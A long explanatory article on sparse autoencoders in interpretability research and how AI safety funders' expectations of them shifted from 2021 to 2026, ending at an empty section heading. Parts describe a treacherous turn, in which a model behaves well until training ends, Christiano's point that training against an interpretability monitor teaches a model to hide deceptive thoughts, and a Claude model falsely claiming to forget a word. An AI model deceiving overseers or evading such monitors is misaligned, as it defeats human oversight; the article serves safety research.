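# How AI safety funders' expectations of sparse autoencoders changed, 2021 to 2026

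## Sparse autoencoders and the funders of AI safety research

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to split that activity into parts that people can often name. In 2023 and 2024 it became the leading method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The method particularly interested people who work on AI safety because an AI system might one day deceive its users. Its outputs would then be poor evidence of what it is doing, and a way to read its internal states would be very valuable. In several 2025 tests, simpler methods did the same jobs as well or better, though other results have favoured sparse autoencoders.

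Philanthropic foundations pay for much of the AI safety research done outside AI companies, and governments have begun to fund it too. Between 2021 and 2026 these funders had to decide how much to expect of sparse autoencoders, and they seldom explained their decisions in public. Much of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders comes from the difference between what they are trained to optimise and what people want to use them for.

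### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. While it processes a token, each of its layers holds a list of numbers called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses two small models, and each activation in the smaller one has 512 numbers. Such an activation is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point.

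A feature is a property of the input or output that the network represents internally, such as "this text is French". The working assumption behind sparse autoencoders is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation for two features as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the features' strengths and W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The activation for formal French prose would then be the sum of a French part and a formal part. There is no settled definition of a feature, however. Elhage and colleagues considered three and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is whatever a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron, but they warned against committing to any definition too early.

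In the layers where researchers speak of neurons, each number in the list is the output of one neuron. Some neurons stand for a single feature, particularly in image models, but this seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This response of one neuron to several unrelated features is called polysemanticity. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives an idea of its scale. GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

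The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The drawback is interference, since an active feature looks like faint activity in the features whose directions overlap with its own.

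Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off in a toy network that had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense (present most of the time), the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference between them causes little error. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

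Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that they can also arise without it. In their example, a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, to represent four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and it determines the next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to build models whose neurons were interpretable from the start. Because of this reasoning and their own failed attempts, they chose to decompose trained models instead.

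### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning finds a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of a few of them. Finding exactly the right few for a given activation is computationally very hard, so a sparse autoencoder uses a quick approximation. Bricken and colleagues preferred this weaker method not only for its speed but also because a stronger one might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot use.

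In the simple form that Cunningham and colleagues trained, the network has two layers. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each direction in its dictionary. It multiplies the numbers in the activation by the matching numbers in the direction, adds up the products, and adds a constant called a bias. The result is large when the activation points along that direction. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The numbers that come out are the values of the latents, which are the units of the sparse autoencoder. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the resulting arrows to give a reconstruction, x̂. In symbols:

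c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one direction, b holds the biases and c is the list of latent values. There are usually many more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues, for example, concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Many papers also call latents "features". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that "latent" has become more common because "feature" now refers to several ideas. The separate word is useful because a latent may not match a feature of the model.

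Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss small over millions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

Training minimizes the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a weight α that the researcher chooses. It pushes most latents to zero on any given token, so each activation is reconstructed as a sum of a few parts. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the result any sparser, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latent values to match.

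Nobody specifies what a latent should mean. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which the latent is most active and proposes a name for it. Later variants of the method mostly change only how the network enforces sparsity.

An example with three features in two dimensions is enough to show the arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, so the features here point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). Suppose that the sparse autoencoder has already found exactly these directions and uses them for both encoding and decoding, with no biases and with α = 0.1.

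When only the feature at 0 degrees is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The encoder's products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative products, which are only interference, to zero, so the latents are 1, 0 and 0. The decoder returns (1, 0), so the error is zero and the loss is just the penalty, 0.1.

If the feature at 120 degrees is also present, the activation is the sum of the two directions, (0.5, 0.866). The products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which gives latents of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The decoder returns (0.25, 0.433), half of the original activation. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is again 0.1, so the loss is 0.35. Someone who read the latents would correctly conclude that the first two features were present and the third was not, but would underestimate both strengths by half. So information can be lost even when the latents are readable and the dictionary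 is perfect. Latents of 1, 1 and 0 would have rebuilt the activation exactly, for a loss of only 0.2, but this encoder cannot produce them because it computes each latent separately and the two features partly cancel each other.

If all three features are present, their directions cancel completely and the activation is (0, 0). Every latent is zero, the reconstruction is exact, and the loss is zero, which is the best possible score for a reading that misses everything. (The fault here lies with the layer, which has already lost the information. That is why the triangle only suits features that rarely occur together.)

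### Why low reconstruction error does not prove usefulness

Researchers can measure how much information a sparse autoencoder loses by replacing the model's original activation with the reconstruction and letting the model continue running. Sharkey and colleagues cite a trial on the small version of GPT-2. Performance fell by 10 percent with sparse autoencoders trained on data for one task, and by 40 percent with ones trained on the full range of text.

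Reducing reconstruction error can defeat the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a dictionary that keeps growing ends up with one latent for every data point, so it reconstructs all the data without explaining any of it. A good reconstruction also does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the concept somebody needs. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lack good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat data have them.

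Bricken and colleagues considered a decomposition useful if people could describe when each latent is active and what it does to later layers, and if the latents together accounted for a good share of what the layer does. They looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether a sparse autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says the underlying problem is the lack of a ground truth, since nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to check the latents against. Researchers use reconstruction error as a stand-in, partly because it is easy to optimise.

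They get around this by testing the method on downstream tasks, which are worth doing for their own sake and whose success people can measure without reference to interpretability, such as flagging dangerous requests. They compare it with a baseline, the simpler or established method that would otherwise be used. If a sparse autoencoder uncovers the concepts in a model, it should beat the baseline on at least some tasks. The most demanding tests are out-of-distribution, meaning they use data of a different kind from the training data.

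The usual baseline for detecting a concept in a model's activations is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples. Given enough French and non-French sentences, for example, training finds a direction that separates the two. The researcher has to decide in advance what to look for and collect the labels. A sparse autoencoder requires neither step, which is much of its appeal to people worried about problems they have not anticipated.

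The corresponding task for changing what a model does is steering, which means altering the model's activations while it runs. Cunningham and colleagues computed the latents for two versions of a sentence, then added the difference, along chosen dictionary directions, to the activation of one version. In the triangle example, adding (−0.5, 0.866) to (1, 0) would insert the feature at 120 degrees. Researchers can also steer without a dictionary, by taking a direction from the difference between average activations on two sets of texts. All of these techniques are white-box, meaning that they use a model's internals. Black-box techniques use only its inputs and outputs, and they can also serve as baselines.

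Sharkey and colleagues raise the possibility that a sparse autoencoder can fail on a downstream task because the model doesn't use the concept a person wants. In that case, the autoencoder may be describing the model correctly and still not help with the task. A funder who wants a scientific account of neural networks could accept that outcome, but a funder who wants a lie detector in the next few years could not.

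### The funders and their size

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, and its staff find most grants through their own research rather than applications.

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them, but it also runs some funds of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which dates from 2019, distributes money from Jaan Tallinn on the advice of part-time recommenders who assess applications. Moskovitz was a second funder in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research, and AI safety is a small part of its AI work.

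Manifund is a platform where researchers post their proposals publicly. It also has regrantors, individuals who each have a budget and decide independently what to fund. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants from 2017, many of them to individuals, and closed in August 2026. Its parent organisation replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund's grants as early-stage, fast and tolerant of failure.

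Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best public comparison of the funders' sizes. This section uses the edition of 1 November 2026, whose figures cover only AI safety, as far as the compiler could separate it out.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 232 | $1bn | 75 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | not listed | $200m | 18 |
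| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 88 | $64m | 10 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 27 | $20m | 2 |
| Manifund | $6m | 144 | $8m | 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund / Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | 20 | $4m | 1 |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and also funds research, has no separate row in the table. It runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some funders outside the table now spend more than most of those in it. For example, the OpenAI Foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025 but, according to the bulletin, is giving $250 million in 2026.

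Manifund warns that the numbers are often best guesses from public information and that the same money may appear in two rows. For example, Longview's $200 million for 2026 is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* arrived at about $350 million by doubling the half-year rise in a running total on Longview's website. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is its planned allocation to catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI safety. Its $409 million for 2025 is the total for two of its funds, which also cover policy work and the training of new researchers, and interpretability is a small part of it. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts, because Coefficient Giving gave roughly twelve times as much in 2025 as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about forty times as much as Schmidt Sciences. A change in Coefficient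 Giving's expectations of a method can therefore have a large effect on the field even if no other funder changes course.

The funders are also not independent of one another. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, supplies $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Agreement between that fund and Coefficient Giving is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent funders would be.

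### Evidence about what funders expect

A funder's expectations of a research method have to be inferred from its calls for proposals, its grants, its staff's statements, and its hiring, all of which are incomplete evidence.

A call for proposals, often called a "request for proposals", is a public invitation to apply that states what work the funder wants. Calls are the most specific evidence because they can name a method and explain why the funder does or doesn't want it. But funders write calls to attract applicants, and a long list of welcome topics does not show how the funder will divide the money among them. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants by other routes, so its calls may cover only a small part of its spending. Funders also sometimes take calls offline. By November 2026, Schmidt Sciences had removed the page for its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, though an archived copy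 remains.

Grants are harder to dismiss because they cost money, but the public lists of them are incomplete. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's database omits a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects.

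Even a complete list of grants would not show why funders made them. A funder may cover an organisation's general costs because it trusts the people there, even if it has no confidence in their method. Practical limits also affect what funders support. In *Closing the LTFF*, a Long-Term Future Fund manager wrote that some of the grants they were most excited about created legal risk for the fund's parent organisation, and that this had gradually narrowed what they were willing to consider.

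Statements by staff, when they exist, come closest to an explanation, but they may be one person's view. The same manager wrote explicitly in a personal capacity and added that colleagues might disagree. Work that a funder commissions is even weaker evidence of the funder's own opinion. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, and the review carries a notice that its perspectives do not necessarily reflect those of any individual author or institution behind it. Its criticisms of sparse autoencoders may therefore not have been Schmidt Sciences' own view, although Schmidt Sciences had the chance to read them in 2025.

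Hiring indicates where a funder plans to direct its attention, because a funder needs people to judge proposals, but it is the weakest of the four indicators. Job descriptions are broad. For example, a Schmidt Sciences posting for fellows in 2027 lists "AI interpretability" among its priority domains, which covers sparse autoencoders, linear probes and much else. Vacancies also follow budgets only loosely. Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October 2026, the year of its $1 billion allocation.

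## The 2021 Open Philanthropy call for interpretability research

In October 2021, about two years before sparse autoencoders became prominent, Open Philanthropy invited grant applications for research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* covered four research directions: interpretability, measuring risks, improving human feedback for training, and truthful AI. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over as much as two years, and applications were due in January 2022.

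Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the call. Chris Olah wrote the interpretability part, with some feedback from them, and they posted it as *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). Olah was a leading figure in Circuits, a series of articles that explained parts of an image-recognition network neuron by neuron, and he later co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. The call is therefore good evidence of what a leading researcher in the field wanted and Open Philanthropy was willing to fund, but weaker evidence of what the funder's staff would have asked for on their own.

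### The argument for reading networks like code

Olah began by separating known safety problems from unknown ones. Developers can anticipate a known problem or see it in the model's behaviour, so testing can catch it and there is reasonable hope that human feedback will fix it. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for. Testing can also miss an anticipated problem, because a model may behave well on its training data and then fail in a situation its training did not cover. In the extreme case, called a "treacherous turn", a model understands how its training works, deliberately behaves well until training is over, and then pursues different goals. More tests of its behaviour may not help, because the model would be trying to pass them.

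Software engineers also cannot test for everything, so they find many faults by reading code and reasoning about it. Olah compared a trained network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the assembly instructions of a complex computer program, which a machine can execute but people find very hard to read. If researchers could translate the parameters back into algorithms that people understand, auditors might catch unanticipated problems in a network the way reviewers catch them in code.

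Olah cited two pieces of evidence in his prompt that this could work. The Circuits articles had already translated small parts of neural networks. Researchers had also examined CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and found neurons for religion, mental health, pregnancy and other sensitive attributes. They could trace some of the neurons' effects. For example, a neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Most research on bias looked at only a few categories, such as race and gender, so the method had found something that few people were looking for. But finding these neurons is far from catching a treacherous turn, because they had recognisable subjects and the case involved no deception.

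The comparison with code is the most doubtful step. Compiled software usually starts as source code that a person wrote, so a readable version once existed. Nobody wrote the algorithms inside a neural network, so there may be no readable version to recover. Olah acknowledged part of this difficulty when he described the assumption that humans can understand every feature as "doing a lot of work".

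### The goal of fully understanding one network

Olah proposed an aspirational goal, which was to reverse engineer one modern network completely. He suggested three possible definitions of success:

- Researchers have a theory of what every neuron does, and can check the theories layer by layer. If they take their account of one layer as given, the weights should produce what they expect to find in the next.
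- Researchers can explain every parameter. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, for example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive at the bottom and nowhere else, because cars have their wheels at the bottom.
- Researchers understand the network well enough to write its weights by hand, without looking at the original.

According to Olah, researchers had roughly achieved all of these for the neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network builds its curve detectors. They then made an artificial version by hand, and its neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the originals did. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters and was the largest anyone had reverse engineered at the time.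 GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, has 175 billion parameters, or 3.5 million times as many.

Olah estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30 percent of InceptionV1 as a whole, far more than of any other network. That figure is a share of the neurons, so it does not mean researchers could explain 30 percent of what the network does. The neurons they understood first may also have been the easiest. Olah wrote that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network, and that success with one would still leave the field far from a general method for networks of any size.

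### The three research directions

Olah suggested that applicants look for new features and circuits, find ways to extend the approach to larger models, or try to resolve polysemanticity.

Olah considered the search for features and circuits a low-risk place to start because researchers could reliably find something new. The same features and circuits often recur in different networks, so each discovery would also make later models easier to study. He also recommended this work because interpretability research can drift into descriptions that do not match what the model is doing, and he thought that having to explain a finding in terms of circuits was a useful check.

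Understanding larger models would require a shortcut. Researchers had already found one, called equivariance, in which many neurons are versions of the same detector, for example at different rotations or sizes. Understanding one of these neurons largely explains the others. Olah wrote that this could simplify circuits in the early layers of vision models by up to a factor of 50. Another possibility was that networks divide into specialised parts, and auditors would need to examine only a few of them. Olah's hypothetical example of a big success was finding that 0.1 percent of a model was responsible for all its social reasoning, so that any deliberate attempt to mislead people would show up there.

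Polysemanticity was the obstacle that sparse autoencoders later addressed. Olah explained it with the example of an auditor checking a model for bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the auditor has probably found bias. But suppose a polysemantic neuron for wheels, females and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls. The auditor cannot tell whether the connection reflects bias or exists only because cars have wheels. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah's slides from 2020, had divided reverse engineering into two steps: understanding all the neurons correctly, then understanding the weights that connect them. The second step depends on the first, because weights between neurons with no clear meaning have no clear meaning either.

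In the call, Olah gave superposition as one theory of why polysemanticity occurs, about a year before Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network. He wrote that, on this theory, one might think of a network as a larger one folded over itself, and he asked whether researchers could "unfold" it into a version without polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do this, but in its simple form it unfolds only the activations of one layer, so even a perfect one would leave the weights between layers unexplained.

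Olah also asked whether training could make networks less polysemantic, perhaps by making their activations sparser, and whether anyone could measure polysemanticity automatically, without human judgement or prior assumptions about which features exist. Such a measure would have helped funders as well as researchers judge progress.

### What applicants had to show

Olah's prompt listed six things that Open Philanthropy wanted from a proposal:

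- The research should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
- A rigorous understanding of a narrow part of a model is better than a looser understanding of the whole.
- The method should be able to discover algorithms that nobody anticipated, and should not assume in advance what the network computes.
- It should work on standard, widely used networks.
- It should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding.
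- It should plausibly scale to complete understanding with enough human effort, so the work must not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

None of these is a test against other methods, and the call did not ask for the comparison with baselines that Open Philanthropy requested in 2025. The closest thing to a test of usefulness was a requirement, in all four directions, that applicants explain how their project would help prevent the failures that worried the funder. Open Philanthropy promised to examine these explanations critically, but applicants only needed a convincing argument, and they were supposed to spend most of the proposal on their planned steps and hoped-for outcome.

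A linear probe does badly on this list because it can only look for a concept chosen in advance. By these standards, a sparse autoencoder could have been the more attractive method to fund even if a probe detected every known concept more reliably. The autoencoder would have been weakest on the first item, because it decomposes activations and does not by itself turn parameters into algorithms.

Olah named some questions of particular interest for safety. One was whether a model is deliberately deceiving its users, which might mean that it internally represents a statement as false but produces it anyway. An answer could lead to a lie detector, and people could measure how well it worked. Olah suggested these questions as good topics but did not require projects to address any of them.

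The call was also narrower than Open Philanthropy's description of interpretability on an undated page about its fellowship for AI researchers. That description includes studying which changes to an input would change the output, and how a model's decisions depend on its training data. Researchers could make progress on either without reverse engineering the model.

### Paul Christiano's case for optimism

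A week after the call appeared, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). He called them off-the-cuff thoughts from someone who was not an expert in interpretability. They give a good idea of why people who worried about AI risk were enthusiastic about interpretability at the time, though they are not evidence of what Open Philanthropy believed.

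Christiano's main fear was that a powerful AI system would deliberately do something destructive. He doubted that this would surprise people who had a reasonably complete account of how the system was thinking. They could tell if it was behaving well only because people were watching. Even partial understanding could help settle disputes about when models are dangerous. Many proposals for training safe AI also relied on interpretability, for example to find cases where a model would behave badly, or to uncover information in the model that would help people judge its answers.

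Christiano did not know whether any interpretability method would ever be strong enough to keep working when developers trained models against it. If they penalise a model whenever the method detects a deceptive thought, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, will change the model so that the method misses such thoughts. He still thought interpretability was "incredibly useful", because it could provide a warning and because many of its uses in training would create less pressure to hide thoughts from it.

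Christiano was less concerned than Olah about scale. He thought researchers almost never had a good understanding of what was going on, even in small pieces of a network, so they did not yet have good methods that only needed to scale. He wanted them to work on understanding small pieces first, and thought they could probably automate the steps later if they learned to do it well. He would suggest focusing on scalability instead if researchers had explained many small circuits and the work was neither getting easier nor teaching them anything general.

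He doubted that polysemanticity could be avoided. He expected that the idea of a neuron's meaning might hardly apply in powerful systems, just as it hardly applies to a single transistor in a computer. But he admitted that he would also have expected existing models to be more polysemantic than they seemed. If he was right about powerful systems, a search for one clear meaning per neuron would fail, but people could still try to write algorithms that they fully understood and that matched the network's performance.

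Christiano also wanted to test understanding this way, by replacing a piece of the network with something people understand and seeing whether performance suffers. *Curve Circuits* included a preliminary experiment of this kind. By his account, setting the curve detectors' activations to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3 percent, and substituting the handwritten version recovered half of the loss. He was cautious about the result because the sample was small. He also pointed out that removing neurons might do so much damage that even a crude statistical approximation would recover half of it. He wanted replacements that worked at least as well as the original.

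Christiano's test was stricter than anything on Olah's list. It was also stricter than the later practice of running a model on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, because people who write a replacement by hand know how it works.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy dates the awards to April 2022. In a list it updated in March 2024, it gives the total across all directions as $15,700,072. The interpretability recipients are David Bau (Northeastern University), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia University), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford) and Roger Grosse (University of Toronto).

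The total and the list of recipients changed between versions. The 2022 version of Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* has a total of $14,459,002. It omits Ganguli but lists the other four recipients, along with Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, whose institutions are not given. By May 2025, the total had risen to $16,604,737 on the page of the same name from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion had joined the interpretability recipients. None of the versions explains the changes.

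They also do not show how much of the money went to interpretability. The March 2024 list has 23 recipients, five of them in interpretability. An equal split would have given those five about $3.4 million combined. If each had one grant within the default limit of $1 million, they received at most $5 million, just under a third of the total.

The lists also don't describe the projects, so it is not clear whether any of them tackled polysemanticity. None of the five recipients co-wrote the 2023 dictionary-learning papers by Bricken and colleagues or Cunningham and colleagues. The grants show that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund interpretability at several universities before sparse autoencoders became prominent, but they are not evidence of an early bet on the method. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language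 models.

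## The dictionary-learning results of 2023 and 2024

In the 2021 call, Olah had asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a version without polysemantic neurons. The first persuasive attempts came in September and October 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues, and then Bricken and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders on small language models. Within a year, three AI companies had applied the method to much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. OpenAI used it on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models.

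| Work | Published | Model | Latents in each dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | 256 to 4,096 in the smaller model |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | One-layer model with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million |
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | June 2024 | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Up to 16 million |
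| *Gemma Scope* | August 2024 | Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) | About 16,000 to 1 million |

### Interpretable latents in small models

Cunningham and colleagues had thousands of latents to judge, so they automated the work. They showed GPT-4 five short texts on which a latent was very active and asked it to explain what the latent responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on ten other texts, half of them chosen at random. They scored each latent by the correlation between its predicted and real activity.

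Scores varied widely among the first five latents in one dictionary. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. Another, which GPT-4 explained as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the explanation was slightly worse than no explanation. On average, though, the latents scored much higher than the individual numbers in the activation, random directions, or the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the method might work less well there, or that people can best explain latents in late layers by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure ignored.

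The researchers also checked what some latents did. Removing a latent that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. In a steering experiment, they tried to make the model complete a sentence such as "Alice gave a snack to" with the answer to a different sentence. They needed to edit fewer latents than principal components to do this. The experiment compared latents with a baseline, but it measured how neatly each method isolates a behaviour that researchers already understood, rather than how well it performs a practical task.

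A typical training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so a small grant could pay for a lot of this research. One of the five authors had support from the Long-Term Future Fund and another had an Open Philanthropy grant, but it is unclear from the acknowledgements whether the money was for this project.

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model because they could train it with little compute and trace each latent's effect on the output almost directly. They trusted human judgement more than any metric, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of each one's activity, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent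 scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it comes from a sample of 162 latents and neurons rated by one person, who was also an author.

The clearest example was a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who examined the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

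Bricken and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder had merely found patterns in the text, which would appear whatever the model was doing. They shuffled the model's weights at random and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. They also trained a second model from a different random start. The typical latent's activity had a correlation of 0.72 with that of its counterpart in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. These results are good reasons to think that many of the original latents reflect something the model learned.

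Together, the two papers seemed to remove the obstacle that had worried Olah. If a dictionary gave "female", "nurse" and "wheel" their own latents, his imaginary auditor could examine them one at a time. That was only the first of Olah's two steps, because the auditor would still need to explain the connections between the latents.

### Why scaling mattered to funders

A one-layer language model cannot plan or deceive anyone, so no dictionary for it could contain the concepts that most worried AI safety funders. In his call, Olah had asked for methods that work on widely used networks and could plausibly scale. According to Templeton and colleagues, a major concern in 2023 was that sparse autoencoders would not scale to the most advanced models and so would have no practical use for safety.

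The concern was partly about cost. Bricken and colleagues considered a layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large. The dictionary would have a million latents, each with 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, or about 20 billion parameters for one layer. Many features would also be so rare that the autoencoder might have to be trained on a large part of the model's original training text. They thought it plausible that training the autoencoder would cost more than training the model.

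They still considered this good news, because much of mechanistic interpretability would now depend on a difficult engineering problem, and leading AI companies are good at those. For a philanthropic funder the implications were less clear. If the engineering worked, money spent on interpretability could help people inspect the systems that the public actually uses. But the companies were much better placed than most grantees to do the engineering, and they did not need a foundation to pay for it. (This is an inference about the choice that funders faced. None of the papers discusses it.)

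Scale also mattered for a more ambitious goal, "enumerative safety". Cunningham and colleagues described this as a dream in which researchers list all of a model's features, explain its computations in terms of them, and can then guarantee that it will not do something dangerous such as deceive people. The guarantee would require a complete list of features for a large model, which is much harder than finding some interpretable latents in a small one.

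### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, though the largest dictionary had 34 million. The researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a latent's proposed description matched the text on which it was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For four latents chosen for their simple interpretations, text that produced strong activity almost always matched the description. Randomly chosen latents were also easier to explain and more specific than randomly chosen neurons.

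One of the four latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When the researchers fixed the latent's value at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about itself by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then briefly let the public talk to a version of the model with the latent turned up, which made this the best-known demonstration of a sparse autoencoder.

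Another latent showed more clearly how abstract latents could be. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but did not respond to the same misspelling in English prose. It also activated on other programming mistakes, such as division by zero. When the researchers increased its activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. Reducing its activation on faulty code led the model to predict the output the code would have produced without the fault.

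The latents most relevant to AI safety were those for deception, flattery, bias, biological weapons and security flaws in code. In one test, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a model of this kind cannot forget a word. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers turned up that latent, the model repeated the word and said it could not really forget it.

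This result came from one prompt, and Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into such latents. They pointed out that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will naturally represent betrayal. The researchers also already knew about the falsehood in the forgetting example, so it does not show that the method would reveal one that nobody suspected.

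### GPT-4 and Gemma Scope

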